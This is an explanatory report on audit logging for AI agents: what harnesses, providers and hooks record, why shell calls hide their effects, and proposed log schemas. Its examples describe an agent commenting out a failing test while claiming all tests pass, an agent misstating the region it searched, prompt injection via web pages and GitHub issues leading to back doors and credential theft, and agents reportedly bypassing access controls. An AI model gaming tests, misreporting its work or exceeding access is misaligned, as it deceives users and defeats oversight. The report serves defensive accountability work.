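# Audit Logging of AI Agent Actions and Recovery of Intent from Opaque Tool Calls

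## What an AI agent's log is and what investigators need from it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Its log records these actions. Developers mostly read logs to fix faults, while investigators read them after something has gone wrong, when they have to prove to outsiders what the agent did. Vispute and Kadam (2026) point out in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* that when a person supervises an agent step by step, that person's memory serves as a rough audit trail. When an agent is triggered automatically and works alone, the only record is what the surrounding software captured.

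*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) was an early argument for keeping these records. It assesses three ways to help regulators and the public find out who uses agents, where, why and how: identifiers that mark an agent's part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Monitoring catches only problems that someone can recognise as they happen, whereas investigators can use logs afterwards to trace a harm and tie it to a particular user's choices. Logs may also reveal harms that build up slowly, if operators retain them long enough. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, partly because a detailed log of an agent that handles someone's affairs also records most of those affairs.

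### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model provider. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with certain arguments. For the Codex shell tool, the arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user. The sequence of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results is called the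 transcript.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour, in which the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out. A record of the request therefore does not establish that the act took place. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, has this gap in its own data. In 48 episodes with two Claude models, the study allowed the agent to read files and denied it a list of other tools. The agent requested other tools anyway. The archive holds the names of those tools, but not whether each call ran or was refused, or what it returned, and that information cannot be recovered. *EnvOS* could report that no file read had strayed outside its limits, but could not extend that claim to the agent's other requests.

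### Four places to make a record

The model provider receives every prompt and generates every output, so its record of the model's inputs and outputs can be the most complete. It can include reasoning that the harness never gets in readable form. Bolin shows that the Codex harness receives a short summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block, which it sends back with the next request. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the earlier items with a smaller list that contains another encrypted item. The provider's record contains little about what happened on the machine, since it holds only the output that the harness returned. There may also be no provider record, because some customers opt for "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their data.

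Developers can have the harness write a structured record, an entry with named fields such as tool, arguments, time and result. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents a research framework whose harness logs the complete context before each model call, the request as sent, every tool definition and tool call, and changes to files in the workspace, all without exposing the logging to the agent. Everyday products keep similar but simpler records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a file for each session, and the auditing software in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) extracts matched pairs of calls and results from those files. A harness that stores only a command and its printed output will miss any effects the command didn't print. It also relies on the provider to report which model answered. The framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* therefore stores both the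 model name it requested and the name the provider reported, though matching names do not guarantee that the underlying model stayed the same.

The operating system can record processes, file access and network connections, whichever program started them, but it lacks the context for them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is asked to tidy up some code, reads a web page containing hidden instructions, and inserts a back door. A monitor inside the agent's software registers a successful "execute script" call, and a system monitor registers a shell process writing to a file. Neither record alone would show an investigator that a hostile page had redirected a harmless task. The operating system also records only what happens on its own machine. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and one form of code execution, on its own servers, so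 the user's computer holds no trace of that work beyond the exchange with Anthropic.

The last party that can keep records is the operator of the service the agent calls, such as a code repository or a bank. It can record what request arrived and what changed as a result, and the agent's operator usually cannot rewrite that record. But as Chan and colleagues note, a service provider generally knows only the outputs relevant to its own service. It often cannot tell whose agent is calling, either. According to a 2026 opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, agents working through shared accounts or borrowed user tokens are hard to identify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

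*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, divides logging methods into those built into the agent's software and those that intercept traffic at its boundaries. Built-in logging has direct access to agent-specific information, while interception does not rely on the agent's internals. An investigator will usually want at least one of each because they tend to fail in different ways, but joining their records takes work. For example, Codex gives each tool call an identifier that links it to its output in the transcript, but an ordinary operating-system log does not include that identifier.

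### What was done, what changed, and why

Investigators ask three questions of these records, and the evidence for one often does not answer the others.

"What was done" refers to the call as it ran. Vispute and Kadam report an agent that described a search in the Montreal region but sent a request that named Ashburn. Anyone relying on the agent's account would have been wrong about which region it searched, and only an independent copy of the request exposes the error.

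"What changed" refers to effects on files, processes, network traffic and the state of remote systems. Investigators cannot reliably infer these effects from the text of a command. A command to delete a file changes nothing if the file is missing, while a short command that runs a script can change a great deal. The command that runs a script is an opaque tool call, meaning that its structured record does not show what it did.

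"Why" is the hardest of the three to answer, since identical actions can have different reasons. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs of an agent diagnosing a database outage. In one, the agent checks a network component because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer. In the other, it checks the same component because it has noticed a telling code in an error message. The tool calls are identical, so no amount of detail about the action would distinguish the two runs. To determine why the agent acted, investigators need the log to include another kind of evidence, and people use the word "intent" for at least four different kinds.

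The first candidate for intent is the user's instruction. *AgentTracer* (2026), a system for detecting hijacked agents, starts from the instruction, which it describes as the most direct expression of what the user wants. It also shows the instruction's weakness with a request to send the quarterly report to an auditor, which sets a goal but leaves out the steps. The second candidate is declared intent, the purpose the agent states for a call before the call runs. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a claim by the model, which the harness can compare with the effects it observes. The third is the reasoning in the transcript, the text the model generates before a call. *EPISTEME* cites earlier research in which such text misrepresented the true reason for an answer, even though it looks like a private view of the decision. The fourth is inferred intent, the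 purpose that an investigator or another model attributes to the call afterwards from the evidence.

Bobadilla and colleagues give an example of a command that shows how these intents can differ. A user asks an agent to make a failing test suite pass, and the agent runs `sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py`, which turns line 22 of the test file into a comment so it doesn't run. Suppose line 22 held the failing check, and the agent never restored it but told the user all tests were passing. The four intents might be as follows.

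| Sense of intent | In this case |
|---|---|
| User's instruction | Repair the code so that it passes the tests |
| Declared intent | Switch off one check briefly, to see whether the other tests pass |
| Reasoning in the transcript | The check itself is wrong and ought to go |
| Inferred intent | Hide a failure that the agent could not fix |

Anyone can confirm the effect by comparing the file before and after, but the motive is uncertain. The investigator's account is the least charitable of the four and has the benefit of hindsight. The agent declared its intent before the result was known, which gives that account one advantage over the investigator's, but the missing restoration counts against it. A single "intent" field would lose the disagreement between the accounts, which is the most informative part of the record, so it helps to store each one separately with its author and time.

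Readers of a log also need to check what its designers mean by "intent". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit trails, uses the word for the proposed tool call, that is, its name and arguments. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, arguing that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, raise privacy and intellectual-property problems, and may fall under a contractual ban on logging. Those are fair reasons, but the "intent" field of such a log would not show an investigator the agent's motive.

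### Debugging, evidence and accountability

Most agent logs began as debugging tools. A developer who reads one generally trusts it and can often run the program again if something is missing, so sampling, truncation and early deletion are reasonable. Logs used as evidence must serve readers who did not make them, may distrust whoever did, and cannot repeat the event. The problem is worse when an incident is reported late. Infosecurity Magazine reported that an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on June 18, 2026 and reached non-public files, and that the agency concerned, Services Australia, received no notice until September 10. A log kept for only thirty days would have been deleted before the agency knew about the incident.

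Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned. The action is recorded but cannot be reconstructed, and the paper proposes separate measures for these two properties. In another of its cases, an agent emails a customer, and the log omits that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent retried with altered text, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who has only the final message cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. If the rule is "no email without approval" and the log does not record approvals, an auditor cannot use it to determine compliance, however many other events it contains.

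Nian and colleagues use these cases to distinguish auditability, auditing and accountability, which people often confuse. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and check its behaviour. Auditing is the work of reconstructing and checking that behaviour. Accountability is the goal, which they define as the ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable, which seems right. But an auditable system may still not be accountable. If an agent has no named owner, a perfect log would show exactly what happened, but nobody would have to answer for it. Even a clear finding of responsibility has consequences only if a contract, a regulator or a court imposes them.

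Governments and scientific bodies now ask for auditability in similar terms. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the outcome of an international meeting on AI safety research that May, lists it among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The guidance says developers should log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes all of this reasoning material. A developer whose harness receives the reasoning only as a summary and an encrypted block could not fully comply with the guidance.

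*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requests comment on related questions. One of them, as summarised in *Shaping the future of AI security* by the law firm Hogan Lovells, is how organisations can ensure that agents log "actions and intent in tamper-proof, verifiable ways". The question does not specify which intent should be logged. Most designs also cannot make a log tamper-proof; they usually aim to make it tamper-evident, meaning that later changes are still possible but can be detected.

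### Hashes, signatures and keys

Tamper-evident and confidential logs use three cryptographic tools. One is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from data of any length. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, almost any alteration gives a different one, and finding two inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. A hash reveals a change only if the checker has a copy of the original fingerprint that whoever changed the data could not replace.

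The holder of a secret key can use it to add a digital signature to data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly that data. The check establishes where a log entry came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not whether the entry is true.

An encryption key is a secret value used to make data unreadable or to make it readable again; some systems use one key for both and others use a pair. Bolin explains that when a Codex customer has zero data retention, OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the data, and the encrypted reasoning passes back and forth between OpenAI and the harness. The customer can therefore archive every block of reasoning but can't read any of them without OpenAI.

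## How a shell command hides its effects from the log

Cryptography can preserve a log entry, but it cannot add information that the harness never recorded. How much the harness records depends heavily on the tool. Suppose an agent calls `delete_record` with the argument `id: 41`. The tool's developer fixed in advance what it does, so the name and argument together describe the effect. An investigator can search the log for every deletion or for every action on record 41. Developers call this a typed tool because it accepts only named arguments of a set kind.

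If the agent deletes the same record through the shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer, the log gives the tool's name as `shell`, as it does for every other shell command. The details are only in the argument, which is a small program in a language that has variables and loops and can start any other program on the machine.

Typed tools can hide effects too. The code behind `delete_record` might also remove every invoice attached to record 41, and a typed tool that accepts a database query or Python code has the same problem as the shell. But a typed call usually gives an investigator a more reliable starting point than a shell call does.

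### How often agents use the shell

The evaluation of *Agent Flight Recorder* replayed five recorded runs of SWE-agent, an academic coding agent. The runs contained only 38 events, of which 18 (47%) were shell commands. Larger counts from 2026 give broadly similar shares. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collected the logs that GitHub displays for agents working in its cloud on public repositories. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) gathered sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and shared its output. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents that write game code, reports a separate share for each model.

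| Source | Tool calls counted | Share made through the shell |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | 38 | 47% |
| Richards and colleagues | 28,487,431 | 37.4% |
| Baumann and colleagues | 1,996,558 | More than 45% |
| *GameLogicBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol | About 47 per session | 30.2% |
| *GameLogicBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 | About 37 per session | 59.6% |

These figures measure slightly different things. The GitHub count includes calls that only read output from a shell that is already running, and nearly all of its sessions come from one product, the Copilot cloud agent. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. All of the agents were writing software, so the shares may differ for agents that do other work.

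Many shell calls aren't opaque, because they just list a directory. Baumann and colleagues found that 5.9% of all tool calls ran build tools and language interpreters such as `make`, `npm` and `python`, and that 1.6% used network programs such as `ssh` and `curl`. The mix of commands varies by model. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that `grep`, which searches text and changes nothing, made up 54.7% of Gemma Instant's shell commands. Another model, Qwen, used `python3`, which can do almost anything, for about 38% of its commands.

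Developers could avoid the problem by withholding the shell, but their agents would probably do worse. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same office tasks with different sets of tools. With only a shell, the agents scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than with only typed tools on tasks at a simulated software company, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on tasks from banking, consulting and law. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

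The same study tested a compromise called programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that can act only through a catalogue of typed tools. A harness could log every action in such a program by name, including each repetition in a loop. Programmatic tool calling generally scored lower than the shell, but Mak and colleagues recommend it where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

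### Ordinary causes of opacity

Shell calls can be opaque even when the agent is not hiding anything. The habits below are normal engineering practice, and most of them save time.

An agent that expects to repeat some work often saves it as a script and then runs the script by name, as in `python3 resize_images.py`. In one of their setups, Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to keep such scripts in a folder that persisted across tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 21 scripts for the software-company tasks and reused 12 of them in later tasks. A log of only one of those later tasks would contain the script's name but not its text. A log of commands such as `make test` is similarly incomplete, because a file in the project defines what `test` does.

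Agents also pack several commands into one call. When the agents had only a shell, at least 94% of their calls contained a pipe (which feeds one command's output into another), a loop, several lines or some similar construction. On the software-company tasks, the median call held four commands. The log typically has one exit code and one duration for the whole call. The exit code can be misleading because, by default, a chain of piped commands returns the exit code of its last command. For example, `pytest | tail -20`, which runs a test suite and prints the last twenty lines of output, normally exits with 0, the code for success, even when tests fail.

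The effects of some commands depend on things the command text doesn't show. `gzip *.csv` compresses every CSV file in the current directory without naming them. If an earlier call changed the directory in a shell that stays open, the log entry may not show which directory was involved. Variables cause the same problem, since `mkdir "$OUT"` creates a directory whose name an earlier command set.

A shell command can start other programs that keep running after the call returns. For example, `npm start &` might launch a local web server in the background and return immediately, so the log entry ends while the server is still writing files. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers' daily use of Claude Code and Codex. Codex moves long-running commands into the background, and the model can use a separate tool, `write_stdin`, to wait for them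 or interrupt them. That tool accounted for about 61,000 of the 253,000 Codex calls with usable timings. To learn how a background command ended, an investigator has to connect log entries that may be far apart.

Package installers such as `pip` and `npm` download third-party software and can run code from a package while installing it. They also fetch dependencies that do not appear in the command. Running the same `npm install` a week later may install different versions.

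Other commands act on remote machines. `ssh staging 'systemctl restart web'` restarts a website on another computer, while the agent's machine records little more than a connection and any returned text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. A reader usually cannot tell from a transcript whether the first request reached the payment service, whether the service carried it out, or whether the agent's software received the response.

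The logged output is often incomplete as well. Harnesses shorten long output to save space in the model's context, and if the log keeps only the shortened version, the middle of a long test report is lost. Sometimes the command itself redirects the output, as in `make > build.log`, which sends standard output to a file that the next build overwrites.

A failed command may still have changed something. If an agent runs `cp a.txt b.txt c.txt backup/` and `b.txt` does not exist, `cp` copies the other two files and exits with an error. Between 4% and 8% of shell calls failed in the shell-only runs by Mak and colleagues. An investigator who filters out failed calls could miss real changes.

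### A worked example: `tidy.py`

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a test suite pass. The agent uses its file-writing tool to create a script called `tidy.py`. Two steps later it runs the script, and the harness logs this line:

```
tool: shell   command: python3 tidy.py   exit: 0   duration: 1.2 s
```

The agent then runs the tests, which pass. The script reads as follows:

```python
from pathlib import Path
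import shutil

test = Path("tests/test_totals.py")
test.write_text(test.read_text().replace("== 118", "== 120"))
shutil.rmtree(".cache", ignore_errors=True)
```

The command changes the total that a test expects from 118 to 120, then deletes a folder of saved results. Both steps could be legitimate, since a price may have changed and left the test out of date, and stale saved results are a common cause of false failures. But the agent may instead have changed the test to match the output of a faulty program.

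An investigator who has only the log line cannot tell:

- what `tidy.py` contained when it ran
- which directory it ran in, and which files it read, changed or deleted
- what those files held beforehand, and whether anyone can restore them
- whether it contacted the network or left another process running
- whether the exit code of 0 means that the script did its job
- why the agent ran it, and whether the user would have approved

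Having the script would answer some of these questions, but not the one about the exit code. If the test file does not contain "== 118", the replacement has no effect and Python does not report an error. With `ignore_errors=True`, Python also continues if it cannot find or delete the folder. The script can therefore exit with 0 after making both changes, one of them or neither. Even if it made both, the passing tests do not show which change mattered, because clearing the stale results might have been enough by itself.

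### Why reading the command is not enough

The most basic obstacle is that the log can lack information needed to determine a command's effects. If the agent runs `tidy.py`, edits it and runs it again, the two log entries can be identical even though the program changed. The effects also depend on the state of the machine, including which files exist, what permissions the agent has and which version of Python `python3` refers to. A better parser for the command text cannot recover these details if they were not logged.

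Searching the log for suspicious words can miss harmful commands because no list of those words is complete. An agent could delete the cache with `rm -r .cache`, with `find .cache -delete`, or with a line of Python. Bobadilla and colleagues note that there are unlimited ways to express the same harmful effect. The method also produces false alarms. A search for `rm -r` would flag `grep "rm -r" deploy.sh`, which only looks for that text in a file.

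Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, also implies that no checker can correctly determine, for every command an agent might write, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as delete a file. In practice, this limit matters less than the missing information. The theorem does not prevent anyone from analysing a particular short script, and a programmer can understand `tidy.py` in a minute.

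Evidence of a shell command's effects has to come from a source other than the log, such as tracing in the operating system's kernel or a comparison of files before and after the call.

### What a careful reader can still recover

The text of a command is often informative. A parser can split a compound command into its parts and list the programs, any file names written out in full, and the files that receive output. That list covers nearly all the effects of `cp notes.txt backup/` but almost none of the effects of `python3 tidy.py`.

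Longer commands can be easier to audit than short ones. In the study by Mak and colleagues, agents working on banking, consulting and law tasks often embedded a whole program in the command, so a log of the command would also contain the program. The median call was 12 lines long, but it was only 5 lines when the agents could save scripts for reuse, because they had moved some of the code into files.

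A full transcript can restore much of that lost text. In the `tidy.py` run, the earlier call to the file-writing tool includes the entire script as an argument. A person or a model reading the transcript can connect the two calls and work out what the script was meant to change. This inference is sound if the log kept the arguments in full and nothing altered the file between the calls. It would fail if the agent had downloaded the script or generated it with another script.

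The session files that coding agents save on the user's computer often contain enough to establish what the agent did. Zhu and colleagues found the raw arguments and results of tool calls in the session files of both Claude Code and Codex, but the reasoning was encrypted, so the files are less useful for establishing why the agent acted.

Baumann and colleagues reconstruct file changes from transcripts on a large scale. Their software replays each file-writing and file-editing call in order, compares the file before and after, and checks the result against the version the developer finally saved to the repository. In this example, the replay would recover the text of `tidy.py`, but it would miss the script's edit to the test file if it covered only calls to the file tools. The saved version might show that the test had changed, but not that `tidy.py` changed it. Projects usually keep caches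 out of the repository, so the folder's deletion would probably leave no trace there. Baumann and colleagues also warn that their reconstruction can be inconsistent when a person and an agent edit the same file at once.

Later steps in the transcript can fill some of these gaps. If the agent opened the test file after running the script, the result would show 120 where the file previously had 118. An investigator can't count on this, because an agent has no reason to inspect a file it believes it has already fixed.

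Whether a reconstruction is good enough depends on how much harm an error would cause. In discussing which commands an agent can safely repeat after a crash, Jarmak notes that repeating `grep` or a compiler only takes time, whereas repeating `git push` or a deployment changes things for other people. An auditor can use the same distinction to decide where to look for stronger evidence. Reading the command is usually enough for a text search, but it doesn't establish what a deployment changed on the live service.

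In some settings, most shell calls are low-risk. Bobadilla and colleagues counted 3,714 shell calls across 400 runs by two models, and the agents labelled 96.3% of them read-only. The agents made 1,989 calls to tools that write or edit files, compared with 98 shell calls that they labelled as lasting changes to the work. The labels were the agents' own, and the tasks were small programming problems. The proportions would also differ for an agent that has only a shell and must make every edit through it.

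The transcript of the `tidy.py` run is probably enough for a developer who wonders why a test now expects 120, but an auditor who has to prove that the script changed the file at that step would need a record of the file before and after the call.

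## Choosing what to record for each tool call

The log line for `tidy.py` had four fields: the tool, the command, the exit code and the duration. A fuller entry should have a field for each thing an investigator might need to know, because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. *Agent Flight Recorder* is a good base for such an entry because it divides each call into eight fields and separates three things that simpler logs combine: the call the model proposed, the command that ran, and what changed.

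### A schema for one call

The schema below keeps those eight fields, adds one for identity, and splits the Flight Recorder's "effects" field in two.

| Field | What to record | Flight Recorder's name |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user, the agent and its operator, the session and the time | None |
| Proposed call | The tool name and arguments, as the model produced them | Intent |
| Policy decision | Each rule the harness checked, its version and its verdict | Policy evaluation |
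| Approver | Who approved the call, when, and the text that person saw | Human approval |
| Command as executed | The exact command or request, with its working directory | Execution |
| Result | Exit code, output and errors | Effects |
| Effects | Changes to files, processes, network traffic or remote systems | Effects |
| Sources read beforehand | Files, web pages and tool outputs given to the model, with a hash of each, and whether the environment was a test or live one | Context provenance |
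| Versions | The model, harness, tools, configuration and any script the command runs | Code provenance |
| Parent call and delegation | The call or agent that requested this one, and the authority it passed on | Delegation provenance |

Identity needs its own field because none of the original eight records who made the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes five layers of authority: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the service that receives the request. The paper argues that an auditor should be able to trace every consequential action to a person and to the limits that person set.

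The approver field should include the text shown to the approver. A developer who clicked "allow" on `python3 tidy.py` agreed to run a script, but may not have known it would change a test. The Flight Recorder's designers also recommend a digital signature tying the approver to the specific action, because anyone who can write to the log could type a name into an ordinary text field.

Result and effects belong in separate fields because an exit code of 0 does not show what `tidy.py` changed. An empty effects field could mean that the harness checked for changes and found none, or that it never checked, so the harness should write "none found" or "not monitored" instead.

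*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that shows why a log entry needs a list of sources. A developer asks an agent to summarise recent issues on GitHub, and one issue contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server and deletes the project's history. The log shows only tool calls that look legitimate. If each entry also listed what the agent had read, an investigator could find the issue and examine its text. The list would not prove that the issue caused the calls, because an agent may read dozens of documents before it acts and the list would not distinguish those that influenced it from the rest.

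To record versions, the Flight Recorder hashes the agent's program, its tool wrappers and any add-on packages. A shell call also needs a hash of the script, taken when the command starts, so that an edit between two runs is visible.

### How two public formats compare

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft. The IETF's tracker listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission, and the August revision expires in February 2027.

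The revised format requires twelve fields, which cover the record's identifier and time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action and its details, the outcome, the level of identity checking, the stage at which the recorder wrote the entry, and links to the previous entry. The model's name is optional. The format has no standard field for the requesting user or for changes to files, although implementers can add their own details.

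A bigger problem for shell calls is that Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record, for privacy reasons. The entry for `tidy.py` would therefore contain the tool name and a hash of the arguments. An investigator who already suspected the command could hash it and compare, but could not search for commands that run Python. Operators may keep the raw text in a separate system linked by record identifier. If they delete that text before the audit trail, the trail will show that the agent used the shell but not what it ran. The Flight Recorder also keeps the payload apart from its fixed-size records, but its design calls for storing the full payload, encrypted.

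OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, supplies data formats that many monitoring products share. It records each operation as a span, which has a start time, an end time and named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. A developer tracing a fault can follow a request through these operations. The software company TinyFish notes that the attributes identify the agent by name, identifier and version, but do not record who authorised it to act or under what constraints.

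The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, and the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026. Guides to them disagree on attribute names. TinyFish gives the attribute for a tool's arguments as `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, while the logging company Axiom gives it as `gen_ai.tool.arguments`, so a search for either name would miss records that use the other. OpenTelemetry advises that existing software built on version 1.36 or earlier should not switch versions by default, so old and new names will probably coexist for some time. Operators who use the conventions should store the convention version number with each record.

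The word "parent" also means different things in these formats, which can mislead anyone combining them. In Sharif's draft, the parent is the previous entry in the session. In the Flight Recorder, it is the event in another agent's log that led to this one, and in OpenTelemetry, it is the operation that started this one. An investigator who treated Sharif's parent field as a cause would conclude that every call caused the next.

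Tracing a task across organisations requires more than a shared field name. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a separate draft, proposes that the parties pass audit information along with the request so that an auditor can link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across their records.

### The `tidy.py` call as a full record

Here is the call written out under the schema, with invented values. The agent wrote the script in call 12 and ran it in call 14.

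```
ENTRY 14-A: BEFORE EXECUTION
time:           2026-10-05 14:03:07.210 UTC
written by:     harness 3.2.1
user:           m.okafor
agent:          code-helper, operated by Shop Ltd
session:        5521
proposed call:  shell {"command": "python3 tidy.py"}
policy:         rule "workspace-shell", version 14: allow
approver:       none required
sources read:   call 9:  tests/test_totals.py, hash 41c7...
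                call 11: output of test run, hash d03e...
environment:    development
versions:       model requested: model-x; reported: model-x
                configuration, hash 77ab...
                tidy.py, hash 9e52... (written in call 12)
parent call:    none
delegation:     none

ENTRY 14-B: AFTER EXECUTION
time:           2026-10-05 14:03:08.430 UTC
written by:     harness 3.2.1
authorised by:  entry 14-A
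executed:       /usr/bin/python3 tidy.py
directory:      /home/okafor/shop
result:         exit 0, 1.2 s, no output
effects:        tests/test_totals.py changed, 41c7... to b816...
                .cache/ deleted, 214 files
                processes left running: none found
                network: not monitored
observed by:    comparison of files, list of processes
```

The hash `41c7...` appears in both entries, so the agent had read the version of the test that later changed. Files can't be restored from their hashes, so the payload also has to include the script and the old test. The record still doesn't include the agent's reason for the change, and anyone checking whether data left the machine would need another source.

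Recording this much takes little storage if full outputs and copies of changed files, which could take far more, are kept elsewhere. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes for them.

### Why one call needs two entries

If a harness saves an entry before it starts a command, an investigator can at least see that the agent was about to act, even if a crash interrupts the call. The entry has to reach permanent storage before the command starts, or the same crash may destroy it. Writing everything in one entry after the command finishes is simpler, but a crash during the command could leave no trace of the call.

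An entry with no matching result is still ambiguous, because the command may have run completely, partly or not at all. For requests to an outside service, Jarmak describes a method in which the agent's software saves the intended operation and an identifier for it before sending the request. If the software crashes before saving the result, its replacement finds the unfinished entry and retries with the same identifier, so the service can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result. The identifier would also help an investigator find the matching entry in the service's own log.

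Entries written before a call runs also provide evidence about policy checks. The first version of Sharif's draft did not specify when a recorder had to write an entry. Sharif later acknowledged that a log written entirely after the fact could follow the format without providing evidence that a check had prevented anything. The August version requires an entry before execution when a policy decision blocks a call or refers it to a person. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires an entry before any action that changes outside state and another recording the outcome. Such paired entries would have closed the gap in the *EnvOS* archive.

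The "before" label does not prove when the recorder wrote the entry. In Sharif's example, an entry marked as written before a sanctions check includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known at that point. A timestamp from an outside authority would be better evidence, and the draft includes an optional field for one.

The outcome field also needs care, because "success" has two meanings in Sharif's format. In an entry written before execution, it means that the policy allowed the call, and in one written afterwards, it means that the call worked. A search for successful payments that doesn't separate the two kinds of entry could include payments that never went through.

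### Capturing calls with hooks

Developers can obtain many of these fields without rewriting the agent. Some harnesses offer hooks, which are points in the agent loop where the harness runs an outside program and gives it a description of the event. *13 million tool calls*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes a large deployment of hooks. Elastic wanted a record of what the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, was doing on Elastic employees' computers.

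Elastic's security team wrote a 280-line script and registered it with Cursor's hooks. Before running a shell command, for example, Cursor pauses and sends the details to the script, which returns "allow" and adds a line to a log file. Elastic's existing monitoring software then sends that line to a central database. In the first two months after a rollout in May 2026, the team collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. One shell command can trigger several hooks, so there were probably fewer tool calls than events. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, so the log contains a lot of evidence about what agents read before they acted.

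Elastic's script approves every action because the company wanted to observe its developers' agents without interrupting them. The script replies to Cursor before it writes to the log file, so if it then fails, the command runs and the log has a gap. Cursor also lets the action go ahead by default if the script crashes without replying. Elastic prefers missing a log entry to blocking an engineer, which is reasonable for a first rollout on laptops. An operator whose agent moves money would want the script to write the entry before replying, and would want to turn on Cursor's option to block the action if the hook fails.

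The script failed to run for two reasons, neither of which produced a visible error. Cursor could not run a script whose path contained a space, and it loaded new hooks only after a restart. Elastic's deployment software reported success even though no events arrived. Anyone installing hooks should therefore run an agent on each kind of machine and check that its calls appear in the log.

Hooks also have blind spots that correct installation does not remove:

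- A hook receives the command `python3 tidy.py`, but the script's changes to files happen in a separate process that doesn't pass through the harness.
- The vendor decides which events trigger a hook and what each description contains. Elastic's log has no record of the model's reasoning for this reason.
- A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script.
- Elastic used Cursor's company accounts to distribute hooks to its Linux machines, so they do not reach someone who logs in with a personal account.

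Elastic recommends comparing the log with a separate inventory of installed software. A machine that has Cursor installed but sends no events is worth investigating.

Elastic's script leaves out file contents, prompts and model responses. This makes it harder to determine from the log whether a poisoned file steered an agent, which was one of the project's goals. An investigator could see that the agent read `README.md` and then downloaded a program, but not what the file contained at the time. A hash of the file would let the investigator check whether a surviving copy was the version the agent read, without logging its contents.

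Each entry includes the original description from Cursor in a field called `raw`. Elastic values this because the log automatically picks up any new details that Cursor adds. But if an update added file contents to the description and the script did not filter them out, they could end up in the log despite the promise to leave them out.

### Searching structured fields

*Agent Flight Recorder* tests whether its fields help an investigator find failures. It plants failures in artificial logs and compares queries on named fields with text searches of a plain log. The comparison measures precision, the share of returned entries that were correct.

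| What the query looked for | Text search | Structured fields |
|---|---|---|
| The policy check on a destructive command | 1 correct of 79 (0.013) | 1.0 |
| Whether another agent had delegated that action | 1 correct of 13 (0.077) | 1.0 |
| The step that read the test environment's settings | 1 correct of 2 (0.5) | 1.0 |

The text search for the policy check used the words "policy_eval" and "guardrail", which matched many unrelated events. Answering the delegation question requires following links from one event to another, but a text search can only return every event that mentions delegation. The plain log scored zero on that task because it had no links from which to rebuild the full chain of events.

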